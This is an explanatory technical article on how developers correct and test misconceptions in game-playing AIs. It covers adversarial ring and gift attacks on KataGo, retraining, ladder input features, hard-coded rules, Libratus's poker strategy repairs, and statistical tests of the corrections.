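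Researchers have tried all three remedies on KataGo's misjudgement of rings and then trained new adversaries to test the results. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports most of this work.

### Starting games from chosen positions

KataGo's developer already had a way to add positions to its training. In a seeded game, KataGo starts from a chosen position, then plays and learns as in any other self-play game. The developer therefore needs to know in which positions the program goes wrong, but doesn't have to supply the right moves.

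One of KataGo's early weaknesses was Mi Yuting's flying dagger, a difficult opening sequence in the corner. According to the release note *Experimental Neural Nets*, some networks trained with 5–10% outside data, which supplied starting positions and "hints". A hint makes the search explore a move more because it may be unexpectedly good. Without a hint, the search would rarely try a move to which the policy gives a tiny probability, so self-play might never reveal that the move works.

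According to the note, the networks might still misunderstand parts of the sequence. Better evidence that the seeding had worked came by accident. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* trained its own Go program without the special positions from which KataGo starts 14% of its self-play games. The professional Ryan Li played the flying dagger against this program, gained a large early advantage and won. He agreed to avoid the sequence in the next game, and the program won. Two games are weak evidence, but the old weakness did return in a program trained without the seeded positions.

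Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a more extreme experiment from 2019. Problem 120 in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, is often called the hardest Go problem, and Go programs missed many of its key moves. KataGo trained on it for a week using 28 graphics processors, without being given people's judgments of which moves were best. About 70% of the training games started from the problem, mostly from positions partway through known lines of play.

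By the end, KataGo had found most of the surprising moves that people had discovered, including one of the strangest, which it found only in the last few days. It also suggested three new moves, which changed the expected result from a 3-point win for Black to a win for White by 1 or 2 points. It still badly misjudged some lines, and in others it needed tens of thousands of simulations to settle on a move. Since nobody has solved the problem, its new solution could also be wrong.

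The other 30% of the games were ordinary ones, to preserve KataGo's general play, which specialized training can weaken. *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* reports that after months of training for the 9×9 board, a KataGo network had become worse at judging 19×19 positions and seemed to have forgotten some important opening sequences.

Training on smaller amounts of special positions appears to weaken a network less. In the last 40 days of a training run that ended in 2020, KataGo's developers experimented with outside data. KataGo's training history lists one large network at 1687 Elo just before the experiments and 1690 four weeks into them. The network had gained 74 points in the preceding three weeks, so the experiments may have slowed its progress, but they did not weaken it.

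The flying dagger and the *Igo Hatsuyoron* problem each start from a known position, so a developer can seed the main branches and then play through them to see what the program has learned. Rings can appear almost anywhere on the board, in many sizes and with many arrangements of stones inside, so no developer could seed them all.

### Adding ring positions

KataGo's training on rings began in December 2022 with hand-written positions. As online players found other examples, the share of self-play games that started from ring positions grew from about 0.1% to a few tenths of a percent. The project page *Early adversarial training* reports that, even without search, a network from May 2023 beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games.

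The researchers then continued training old adversaries against newer versions of KataGo. The first adversary in the table started from the original adversary, and the other two started from the first. The second column compares how much training on ring positions each network had received, and the third gives the adversary's additional training in days on one V100 processor.

| KataGo network | Training on rings (May 2023 = 1) | Adversary's extra training | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits |
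|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1 | 1,155 days | 47% |
| December 2023 | 3.3 | 1,098 days | 65% |
| May 2024 | 4.7 | 293 days | 75% |

New attacks did not become harder to find, as they should have if KataGo had been gradually learning to handle rings in general. This comparison is rough because the researchers changed several training settings between runs. They also suspect the second adversary trained on an unnecessarily slow schedule and happened to settle on a strategy that was hard to improve.

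KataGo learned to resist each attack after its developer added positions from that attack to its training data. Between December 2023 and May 2024, the second adversary's win rate against KataGo fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits per move.

Retraining may also have limited the kinds of ring that worked. The second adversary built almost the same arrangement of stones inside the ring in every game, and the researchers suspect that KataGo had learned to handle many of the alternatives. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, failed more than 20 times before he beat the December network with this method at 512 visits. The third adversary's larger ring was much easier to copy, and he beat the same network with it on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

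### The gift attack

The researchers also trained an adversary from an early version that had not yet learned to build rings. It found a different weakness in the December 2023 network and won 91% of its games against that network at 512 visits. They estimate that the network becomes superhuman at about 64 visits. Training the adversary took 6% as much computing time as training KataGo.

The attack gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) explains that KataGo then tries to take one stone back, but the superko rule forbids the move because it would repeat an earlier position.

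A simple example involves three neighbouring points on the edge of the board. Black's stones surround the left and middle points, and KataGo's white stones surround the right one.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | empty | White | empty |
| White plays on the left | White | White | empty |
| Black plays on the right and captures both stones | empty | empty | Black |
| White wants to play in the middle and capture Black's stone | empty | White | empty |

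The last row is the same as the first, so White's recapture is illegal if the rest of the board has not changed. This gives Black time to secure the space. A Go group is permanently safe if it surrounds two separate spaces, called eyes. The adversary arranges the position so that the captured space becomes the second eye of a large group, which survives when it should have been lost.

White could still escape by making a threat elsewhere. If Black answered it, the board would be different and White could legally recapture. So when Pelrine copied the attack, he gave KataGo as few chances to make threats as he could.

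The project page *Positional adversarial training* describes one game in detail. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, but Black could not yet use them to save anything. Another such offer at move 344 revived a black group at the top of the board. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

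KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and one of its inputs marks the points where the rule forbids a move. That input may not help much here, because the recapture becomes illegal only after Black has taken the stones. But White would gain nothing by giving up the stones even without the rule, so failing to foresee that the recapture would be illegal can't be the whole explanation.

More search largely prevents the mistake. The adversary's win rate fell sharply above 1,024 visits, and Pelrine, who won when KataGo used a single visit, failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. The researchers suggest that KataGo makes the mistake when it searches enough to rate the gift highly, but not enough to find what Black does next.

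KataGo's developer found that older networks also misjudged these positions, so the weakness probably predated the training on rings, which hadn't fixed it. KataGo's training later included positions from the gift attack, and the adversary then lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions cover only the attacks that people already know about. The researchers therefore tried to automate the process, starting with a KataGo network from before the ring training:

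1. Train KataGo, with 18% of its games against a fixed copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
2. Stop when its results against that adversary no longer improve.
3. Train the adversary against the new KataGo network until it wins most of its games or runs out of its computing budget.
4. Repeat from step 1.

KataGo trained only on its own moves in the games against the adversary, so these games supplied about 10% of the training data. The researchers chose this share after earlier trials, in which KataGo often became much weaker at ordinary Go with 20% or more and learned to beat the adversary more slowly with 5% or less.

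After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the adversaries it had trained against, usually in well over 90% of games at 256 visits. It rarely won every game, and it still lost often when it searched only a few positions. It also became slightly weaker at ordinary play, losing 66% of games to the original network when both used 4,096 visits.

The researchers then tested it against three adversaries that it had not met in training:

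| Adversary | Starting point | Computing time, as a share of KataGo's | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round adversary | Eighth-round adversary | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| "Atari" adversary | Early version, before rings | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| "Stall" adversary | Original ring adversary | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

The ninth-round adversary won 90% of its games when KataGo searched less. All three adversaries still captured rings. The ninth-round adversary used a small, diamond-shaped group inside the ring, and the stall adversary began by passing several times.

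The atari adversary exploited KataGo's normally sound habit of connecting its stones when an opponent threatens to split them. In Go, two pairs of stones with a gap between them form a "bamboo joint". If the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the player can connect the pairs by playing at the other. The adversary made KataGo build a ring containing several of these joints, surrounded it, and threatened to split one. KataGo connected the joint and filled its own last liberty, so the adversary could capture the whole ring. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing some of the adversary's stones, many of which were one move from capture ("in atari").

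Because the process ended with an attack, the result shows that KataGo was still vulnerable, but not that further rounds would have been useless. A tenth round of training would probably have protected KataGo against the ninth adversary, as earlier rounds did against earlier adversaries. It matters more whether winning would have been harder for the next adversary, but this is unclear from the nine rounds. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly, but the ninth could beat every earlier version of KataGo, so the weaker three had probably failed to find attacks that existed.

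The 26% figure also needs care because KataGo's total includes its original training and the compute used to train its adversaries. The nine rounds of defensive training took only 282 processor-days, while training the nine adversaries took 5,114, including 1,005 for the last one. Finding new attacks took far more compute than teaching KataGo to resist known ones, which limited how many different attacks the researchers could include.

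### Changing the network

Every program known to have lost to ring attacks used, or probably used, a convolutional network like KataGo's. A vision transformer doesn't have to pass information around a ring from one point to the next, so it might avoid the problem.

The researchers built a 16-layer vision transformer that divides the board into squares of 2×2 points, and trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 processor-days. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays about as well as the best humans. It reached ninth place on a public server with 65,536 visits, and it won two of its three games against professionals.

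The new program, a transformer, had the same weakness. The original ring adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of its games when the program used 512 visits. After another 409 processor-days of training, the adversary won 78% when the program used 65,536 visits.

A small test shows that the ring itself misled the network. On an 11×11 board, the researchers set up a ring in a position that Black was winning. With 512 visits, the program gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. With 2,048 visits, the program also judged the original position correctly.

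These results are strong evidence that convolution is not the sole cause. An attack trained on one design also worked on the other, which suggests that the two share a weakness. The researchers also trained a smaller convolutional network in the same way as the transformer, and it was highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary during training, as they grew stronger at ordinary Go.

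A deeper transformer might still do better, since recognising a ring may take many steps of computation. The researchers doubt that a few more layers would help, because their transformer failed even on small boards, where rings are shorter. They also cite a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network, which judged a set of ring positions more accurately than a convolutional network did but still got some wrong.

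Transformers have since become KataGo's standard design. According to KataGo's training site, the first official release to support them came out in July 2026, and self-play began switching to them in late August. By September, the highest-rated network was a transformer, and KataGo's developers thought that fixing some training problems would make these networks even stronger. The ratings come from games between KataGo networks, none of which tries to build a ring. The site gives no results against ring adversaries, and the earlier experiment is a good reason not to assume that the new networks are safe from them.

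### Training against a population

If the design isn't the main cause, self-play is a likely suspect, because a program that considers rings safe will rarely attack its own.

Each of the nine rounds added one outside opponent, but every opponent developed from the previous one and used rings. A larger population could include more varied opponents. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes this approach as promising and cites AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II.

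AlphaStar trained in a league, where its main agents played against themselves, frozen copies of earlier agents, and "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses. Some exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, while others looked for weaknesses across the whole league. The frozen copies kept old strategies in the training games, so a main agent that forgot how to beat one would start losing to it again.

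The KataGo experiment had some of these features. Its adversaries acted as exploiters, and games from earlier rounds stayed in KataGo's training data. A Go league could add adversaries trained from different starting points, which is how the researchers found the gift attack. But this would multiply the part of the process that takes the most computation, and the experiments didn't test whether the extra variety would be enough.

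AlphaStar's record is a reason for caution, because it did not become clearly superhuman. In 2019, Jane Street suspected that the problems that prevented this had the same causes as the blind spots of Go programs, namely fragile learned models and too little exploration of some strategies.

The researchers also suggest methods that aim directly for a strategy no opponent can exploit. DeepNash, which uses one of these methods, learned to approximate such a strategy in the board game Stratego. Another option is to let the program keep learning while adversaries train against it, so that the adversaries no longer have a fixed target.

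### Examples or a general rule

KataGo may have failed repeatedly because retraining taught it particular kinds of ring but not the rule they have in common. A person who can defend against one ring attack can almost certainly defend against the others, because the defender usually has to capture the stones inside before the opponent captures the ring. KataGo saw many games in which this decided the result, but a different arrangement of stones could still defeat it.

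Alternatively, KataGo may not have seen enough kinds of ring. Wang and colleagues found that their adversary needed more computing time for the same gain in win rate against the retrained network than against the original. They thought it plausible that, after much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take too much computing to be practical.

The amount of training alone is unlikely to be the problem. Adversary games made up about 10% of the data in the nine-round experiment, while KataGo's official run started at most a few tenths of a percent of its games from ring positions. Both versions lost to new rings. A lack of variety could still be the problem, since 10% of the data can consist of very similar games.

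The best evidence on whether retraining generalizes comes from an attack that the nine-round program never trained against. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that the program became steadily better at resisting this attack, the December 2023 adversary, during the first four rounds, although it was training against other rings. It must therefore have learned something that applied beyond its training examples. It stopped improving after the fourth round.

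This fits a mixture of the two explanations. KataGo learned some of what rings have in common, but the later rounds added little, either because it had reached the limit of what this training could teach or because the later adversaries were too similar or too weak. To find out which, researchers could divide ring positions into families by the shape of the stones inside, train copies of KataGo on different numbers of families, and test them all on families left out of training. If the error on the unseen families kept falling as the number of training families grew, the remedy would be to train on more of them. If the error levelled off while the copies still mastered every family they trained on, more examples of this kind would probably not teach KataGo the rule.

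## Correcting a misconception with added features, rules or search

In retraining, a network has to learn a rule from examples. If ordinary code can work out the answer, developers can instead give the network that answer directly, or stop the program from making the mistake. The best-known case in Go is the ladder, a forced chase that human beginners understand after a few examples but that is hard for networks to learn.

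### A chase across the board

A ladder starts when a stone has one liberty left, so the attacker can capture it on the next move. The defender places a second stone on that liberty, which gives the pair two liberties. The attacker fills one of them, and the pair is again one move from capture. As this repeats, the stones zigzag diagonally across the board. At the edge, the defender can't gain any more liberties and loses the whole chain.

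The chain escapes if the defender already has a stone, called a ladder breaker, in the ladder's path. When the chain reaches the breaker, it gains an extra liberty, leaving the attacker with a long trail of weak stones. A ladder near one corner can therefore depend on a single stone near the opposite corner, and moving that stone by a point or two can reverse the result.

A convolutional network has to carry information about the breaker back to the start of the ladder. Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, explains that information in Leela Zero's network can travel at most two points per layer. The network's 40 layers are easily enough to cross a 19×19 board, but learning a rule that works for every starting point, direction and distance is harder. Training games also give the network little practice, because players can see how a ladder will end and almost never play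 it out.

Search also has trouble with ladders. A ladder can take about 60 moves to read, as xela notes in *How LZ reads out ladders*, a forum post on Leela Zero. A person can follow it quickly because every move is forced, but a tree search spends some of its visits on other moves at every step. If 90% of the visits follow the ladder at each step, only 0.9⁶⁰, or 0.18%, reach the end, which is about three visits out of 1,600. If 99% follow it, more than half reach the end. Search can therefore read a long ladder only if the policy and evaluation keep it on the forced moves.

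### Ladder mistakes during training

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) measured ladder mistakes in a program built at Facebook to reproduce AlphaZero. An early version won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. In some of those games, its estimate of its winning chances dropped suddenly, which the researchers took as a sign of weaknesses such as ladder mistakes. The professionals couldn't keep the advantage, however.

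According to the appendix of *ELF OpenGo*, the researchers took 100 ladder positions from games the early version played on a server for Go programs, then rotated and reflected each position to make eight variants. They trained a new network on about 20 million self-play games and tested it on these positions during training.

The network's ladder play improved overall but fluctuated a lot. It got worse each time the researchers reduced the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, and then recovered. The program still misread some ladders late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move reduced these mistakes but didn't eliminate them, even though it made the program about 400 Elo points stronger, or about 200 points per doubling.

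Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks aren't well suited to ladders and memorise particular situations instead. The fluctuations fit this explanation, but they may not be specific to ladders, because the program's strength against fixed opponents also varied. The researchers chose difficult positions, so the results don't show how often the program misread ladders in ordinary games. They reported how often it made mistakes, but not whether it usually overrated or underrated ladders. In one printed example, the program starts a ladder that it wrongly evaluated as favourable.

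### How Leela Zero recognises a breaker

Du examined the internals of Leela Zero's network to find out how it evaluates ladders. The network's inputs are only the positions of the stones over the last eight turns and whose move it is, with no feature that marks ladders.

Du made 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether there was a ladder breaker. The policy gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. The network could therefore distinguish many simple working ladders from broken ones without search.

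To find the activations responsible, Du used activation patching, with the breaker as the only difference between the two positions. The effect of a patch is

effect = (L_patched − L_none) / (L_breaker − L_none)

where L is the logarithm of the ladder move's probability. An effect of 0% means that the patch changed nothing, and 100% means that the network treated the position as if the breaker were there.

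Patching one of the 256 channels in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, enough to lower the probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. In one example, information about the breaker needed at least four layers to reach the ladder, and the most important channel responded about as early as it could.

However, the network had not learned one general rule. This channel worked for only one of the four diagonal directions, and the network had similar channels for the others. Its judgement was also much worse when the chase had run for fewer or more moves than in Du's main tests. Du attributes the trouble with longer ladders to their rarity in training. These results partly support the idea that the network memorises situations, although it could recognise breakers in various places on the board.

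The channel also responded in nearly the same way after Du moved a stone so that there was no ladder. It seems to detect possible breakers, while other parts of the network recognise the ladder, so a mistake could come from either.

Du's patch was a test rather than a repair. To insert the right activations during a game, a program would first have to know whether there was a breaker, and it could then give the network that answer as an input instead.

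### Giving the network the answer

Many Go programs use added code or input features to handle ladders. Du reports that programs from the original AlphaGo to KataGo relied on separate code to read ladders, and KataGo still did so in 2023. The research networks in *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) also received ladders and liberties as inputs.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo's ladder features. Ordinary code marks the stones that could be captured in a ladder, now and in the previous two turns, and the moves that would catch an opponent's stones in one. The network still has to learn whether a ladder is worth playing, since capturing a few stones may matter less than a move elsewhere.

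The program has to calculate these inputs for every position the network evaluates. A contributor to the forum discussion *Deep learning and ladder blindness* points out that a program that checks ladders only at or near the current position can still misjudge ladders that appear deeper in the search.

KataGo's other special inputs include groups with one, two or three liberties and "pass-alive" areas, which are safe however many moves the opponent makes in a row. Wu also trained the network to make extra predictions, including the final score and which player would own each point at the end of the game.

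These extra targets help the network to learn which part of the board it misjudged. A lost game alone doesn't reveal this. The ownership error that training tries to reduce is

ownership error = −(1.5 / b²) × sum over all points of log ô

Here b is the width of the board and ô is the probability the network gave to the player who ended up owning the point. Suppose the network gives White a 95% chance of owning 40 points that Black eventually captures, and gives the right owner 95% on the other 321. The error is about 3.0 for each of the 40 points and 0.05 for each of the others, before multiplying by the constant. The 40 misjudged points therefore account for 88% of the total, so most of the correction goes to them.

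Wu tested both additions by training versions of KataGo without them for about two days:

| Version | Elo | Training time to reach that rating, compared with the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 1329 | 1.00 |
| Without the special inputs and two adjustments to passing | 1168 | 1.55 |
| Without the ownership and score targets | 1139 | 1.65 |

The 161-point difference in the second row means the full version would score about 72% against the version without the inputs. But Wu removed the ladder inputs along with all the others and the passing adjustments, so the test doesn't show how much the ladder inputs contributed. It also measured playing strength, not ladder mistakes. A more direct test would remove only the ladder inputs and compare the two versions on positions like those in *ELF OpenGo*.

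### Why rings are harder than ladders

KataGo had the liberty inputs and the ownership targets, but it still misjudged rings. One reason may be that the inputs mark a group only when it has three liberties or fewer, and by then it may be too late to save a ring. Code could easily count a ring's liberties and give the network the exact number.

An exact liberty count might not be the right number to give the network. A reader commenting on Du's article explains that strong players care more about how many moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. A group with two liberties might take three moves to capture if the opponent first has to connect some stones. This number can also depend on which of the opponent's groups is involved. The reader also thinks that networks probably overcount a ring's eyes as well as its liberties. If so, an exact liberty count would correct only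 part of the error.

In some positions, exact solvers can determine whether a group will live. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 problems that such programs have solved on a 19×19 board. The solvers save time by identifying the part of the board that affects the result and ignoring moves outside it. But a ring in a real game can involve much of the board, and KataGo would need an answer for every position in its search.

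### A rule against passing too early

Some mistakes are simple enough for a rule to prevent. In the passing attack, KataGo ended the game by passing before it had secured its territory. The patch described in *Adversarial policies in Go* forbids KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own territory, so it has to keep playing until that territory is secure.

The rule works because the mistake is always the same move, and code can check exactly when to forbid it. Playing on also does KataGo little harm in most games, though the games take longer. The patched examples on the project's website last 345 to 385 moves.

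The patch doesn't change the network, so KataGo may still evaluate those positions wrongly. KataGo's training may have contributed to the error. In Wu's self-play games, KataGo didn't have to capture enemy stones inside pass-alive areas, so it could safely pass and leave them there. The network may have learned to do the same in areas that only looked safe.

No equally simple rule would stop the ring attack. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the researchers could patch the passing error by hand, but that retraining only partly corrected the ring error. Surrounding an opponent's stones is often good play, so a rule against building rings would forbid many sound moves. A rule to defend any ring that was short of liberties would have to specify when the danger was real and which move would save the ring. If the rule triggered too early, an opponent could make KataGo waste moves.

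Adversaries can exploit even simple rules. One used the ban on early passing to force KataGo into moves that lost stones. The "stall" adversary exploited another rule by passing in the opening. When it passed as Black, KataGo could have won at once by passing too, because White receives extra points for moving second. But according to *Iterated adversarial training*, one of KataGo's default settings prevented this. Turning the setting off defeated the attack.

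### Repairing a poker strategy overnight

The poker program Libratus used its opponents' play to decide which parts of its strategy to improve. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes how Libratus beat four top professionals in a two-player version of the game. This version has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve, so the program first computed a "blueprint" strategy for a simplified game with fewer bet sizes.

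If an opponent bets $101 and the blueprint includes only bets of $100 and $200, the program can respond as if the bet were $100 with little effect on the result. But a bet of $150 may call for a different response from a bet of $100 or $200, and a good opponent could exploit the program's error by betting that amount repeatedly.

Brown and Sandholm calculated how much a perfect opponent could win in a small poker game when the program's strategy left out one of the three bet sizes. The opponent could win 1,465 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand when the program rounded the missing bet to a nearby size, and 119 thousandths when it worked out a separate response using their safest method.

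Libratus could solve the later parts of a hand in this way during play, but early in the hand too much of the game remained. It therefore worked on the first betting round overnight:

1. At the end of each day, it counted the bet sizes that its opponents had used most.
2. It chose three sizes based on how often they had come up and how far they were from the nearest size in the blueprint.
3. It calculated a strategy for responding to each one.
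4. In the morning, it added the strategies that had become reasonably stable.

A bet of $150 that came up 200 times might take priority over a bet of $101 that came up 300 times, because rounding the $101 bet causes so little error.

Libratus mostly used its opponents to find gaps in its own strategy. It then calculated responses that should work against anyone, so the opponents did not have to show it the right play. Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm worked, contrasts this with programs that look for mistakes in an opponent's play. Those programs become vulnerable if the opponent changes strategy.

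These gaps came from the designers' choice of bet sizes, not from a false rule learned in training, so they weren't misconceptions in the strict sense. Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands, but it is unclear how much the overnight repairs contributed, because no opponents played an otherwise identical version without them.

### When more search repairs an error

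More search corrects a bad evaluation if it reaches positions that the program evaluates correctly. Otherwise, the error tends to remain. For example, more search largely stopped the stall adversary but not the original ring adversary.

In poker, search can make a strategy worse by relying on a false assumption about the opponent. Brown and Sandholm compared two ways of solving the last part of a hand in more detail. The "unsafe" method assumes that the opponent is following the blueprint. The "safe" method is designed to make the opponent no better off than under the blueprint, whatever the opponent does. The table shows the exploitability of each strategy, in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

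| Game | Blueprint only | Unsafe method | Safe method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-round game | 91.3 | 5.51 | 22.6 |
| Large two-round game | 41.3 | 397 | 9.84 |
| Three-round game | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

The unsafe method worked best in the first game but made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable in the second.

Even the safe method depends on estimates of what each of the opponent's hands is worth. Libratus takes these from its blueprint, so the finer calculation can inherit the blueprint's errors. Brown and Sandholm prove that if every estimate is within Δ of the true value, the new strategy's exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest that any change to those parts of the game could achieve. For example, if the estimates are off by no more than 5 thousandths of a big blind, the extra loss is at most 10 thousandths.

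### Choosing a method

Developers could also change the network's internal computation, as researchers did when they steered Leela away from its bias toward safety. Removing a misleading input, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong, also changes the features. The table compares the main options.

| Method | What developers need to know | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Positions where the error occurs, or an opponent that can reach them | A lot of computing, most of it to find new attacks; sometimes weaker ordinary play | The network learns to handle the examples but not new variants |
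| Added features | Something that code can calculate and that largely settles the question | Code written for one game and run on every position; new training | The feature leaves out what matters, or the network uses it badly |
| Hard rules | Exactly when the mistake occurs and what to do instead | Little computing, but some loss of flexibility | The rule forces a bad move in an unusual position, and opponents exploit it |
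| Search | Little about the error, as long as looking further ahead exposes it | More computing on every move | The search relies on the same wrong evaluation or never examines the right line |
| Editing the network | Which activations contribute to the error | Detailed study of one network, then little computing | The edit spoils good moves, or the error persists through other activations |

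## Judging whether a correction worked

After correcting a misconception, a developer needs to find out whether the original error is gone, whether the whole class of errors is gone, whether anything else got worse, and how much effort it would take to find a new exploit. Before testing, the developer should freeze the corrected program and write down what will count as a failure. If training continues during the tests, the results will come from several different versions of the program.

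### Is the original error gone?

The tester starts by recreating the situation in which the error appeared. Suppose the corrected program plays n games there without making the mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean games is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Games without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
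|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A system that plays 100 games without failing could still have a failure rate of 3%. The gift adversary lost all 200 of its games against the retrained KataGo, but its true win rate could have been 1.5%. At that rate, an opponent who could play as often as they liked would win about once in 67 games.

The old version should play the same games for comparison, because even an uncorrected program that makes a mistake in 1% of games will get through 100 games without it 37% of the time. The tester should also count only the games in which the relevant class of positions came up. If KataGo built a ring in 20 of 100 games and made no mistake in those 20, its true error rate in such games could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

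Near-identical games count for less. Two programs that always make the same move in the same position will play one game 100 times, which is a single test. In less extreme cases, the number of independent games is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of games from each starting position and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 10 games from each of 20 starting positions and a correlation of 0.5, 200 games are worth about 36, and the limit rises from 1.5% to about 8%. A run without failures can't reveal the correlation, so the tester has to estimate it from the old version's games or assume the worst, which is 1.

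The amount of search used in testing also affects the result. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that in the last of KataGo's nine rounds of defensive training, its win rate against the latest adversary stayed at around 97% with 300 visits per move but rose from 49% to 74% with eight. A tester who used only 300 visits would have missed this improvement. The other settings should match those the program will use in practice. In one of the paper's runs, an adversary's win rate was about 14% higher in training than in evaluation, where the victim played with different settings.

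### Is the whole class gone?

A program can stop making the original mistake by memorising the examples used to correct it. To check for this, the developer should set some positions aside before the correction begins and never train on them.

It is better to set aside whole games for testing, or whole families of positions, such as every ring with a certain arrangement of stones inside. Dividing the positions at random is not enough, because if 1,000 positions come from 50 games, most of the test positions will be only a move or two away from a training position.

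The test set should also include positions in which the old rule gave the right answer. If NeuroChess had learned never to move its queen to the centre, it would have passed any test that contained only positions with exposed queens. The tester can calculate the mean error separately for safe and exposed queens, before and after the correction.

Held-out positions cover only variations that somebody thought of, so the next step is to train a fresh adversary against the frozen program. The old adversary is a misleading test because the correction was designed to beat it. For example, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that further training raised the original ring adversary's win rate against the retrained KataGo from 0% to 92%.

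Testing a corrected system against an adversary already trained on another program is a useful first check that takes little compute. The adversary from the last of the nine rounds had never played KataGo's December 2023 network, but it won 66% of its games when that network used 256 visits and 36% when it used 4,096. If the adversary loses, that is only weak evidence that the correction worked. The gift adversary won no games against the original KataGo network or the transformer, even when they used only four visits, because its method was specific to one opponent.

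Testers should train at least two new adversaries, starting from different parameters. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes an adversary that started as a copy of the original KataGo network and made no progress against that network in 50 million training steps. Adversaries with other starting points beat the same network almost every time. A tester who had tried only the copy might have concluded that KataGo had no weakness.

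The tester also needs a rule for unfinished games. While training against KataGo, the gift adversary learned to drag games out, and 59% of them reached the move limit. The researchers feared that it was stopping in positions that looked won but that it would have lost if play had continued. They counted unfinished games as losses, and later as worse than losses, until the adversary stopped dragging games out.

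If a new adversary beats the corrected system, someone has to look at the games to see how it won. If it used a new kind of ring, the correction did not cover the whole class of ring errors. A win by another method, such as the gift attack, reveals a separate error and does not show whether the correction for rings worked.

The same researchers propose comparing the program with a person. An observer who knows how a game ended picks some of the program's decisions, and a person of ordinary skill who doesn't know the outcome makes them instead. If the person consistently gets a much better result, the program fails the test. All of the corrected Go programs failed, because an amateur can defend against the attacks almost every time.

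### Did anything else get worse?

A match between the old and new versions measures the effect on general strength. If the new version scores a share s of the points, rearranging the Elo formula gives the rating difference:

d = 400 · log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

A score of 55% corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points, from 400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45). For comparison, Stockfish's developers report a gain of up to 46 points from version 17 to version 18. The KataGo network from the nine rounds lost 66% of its games to the original, a deficit of 115 points by the same formula. The researchers themselves estimated the deficit at 107 points at the same level of search.

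Detecting a small difference in playing strength takes many games. If neither side draws, a 55% score over 100 games has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the true difference could be anywhere from −33 to +106 Elo. Checking the score after every game and stopping as soon as it looks significant is also a mistake, because luck will eventually make many changes that have no effect look good or bad.

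The sequential probability ratio test lets a tester check after every game without this problem. Stockfish's developers use a version of it on Fishtest, a system that spreads test games over many computers. The tester chooses two hypotheses, such as:

- H0: the correction made the program 35 Elo weaker, so it scores 45% against the old version.
- H1: the correction did not change its strength, so it scores 50%.

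After each game, the tester updates the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better H1 explains the results than H0. Without draws, W wins and L losses give

LLR = W · ln(0.50/0.45) + L · ln(0.50/0.55)

Each win adds 0.105 to the log-likelihood ratio and each loss subtracts 0.095. The test accepts H1 when the ratio rises above ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, accepts H0 when it falls below −2.94, and continues otherwise. These limits keep the chance of accepting the wrong hypothesis to about 5% if one of the two is true. With equal wins and losses, the ratio reaches the upper limit after about 586 games.

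For games with draws, Debian's *SPRT.cpp*, the test code of a Go program, adds a third term of the same form. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that Fishtest instead counts games in pairs, with five possible results ranging from two losses to two wins. This requires fewer games and avoids treating two games from the same opening as independent.

Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the hypotheses that Stockfish uses to test changes. For a change meant to add strength, tests with short thinking times compare a gain of 0 points with a gain of 2. For a change that only has to avoid doing harm, the two hypotheses are −1.75 and +0.25 points. The points are in "normalized Elo", a scale on which the expected length of a test doesn't depend on how often games are drawn.

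The second kind of test suits a developer who has corrected one narrow fault. In August 2026, a Stockfish developer changed how the program cuts short its search, to help it find checkmates. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026) records that the new version won 52,600 games, lost 52,529 and drew 98,295, and that the ratio reached 3.37. The change passed, but this doesn't prove that it left the program no weaker, because the test is about equally likely to accept either hypothesis if the true effect lies halfway between them, at −0.75.

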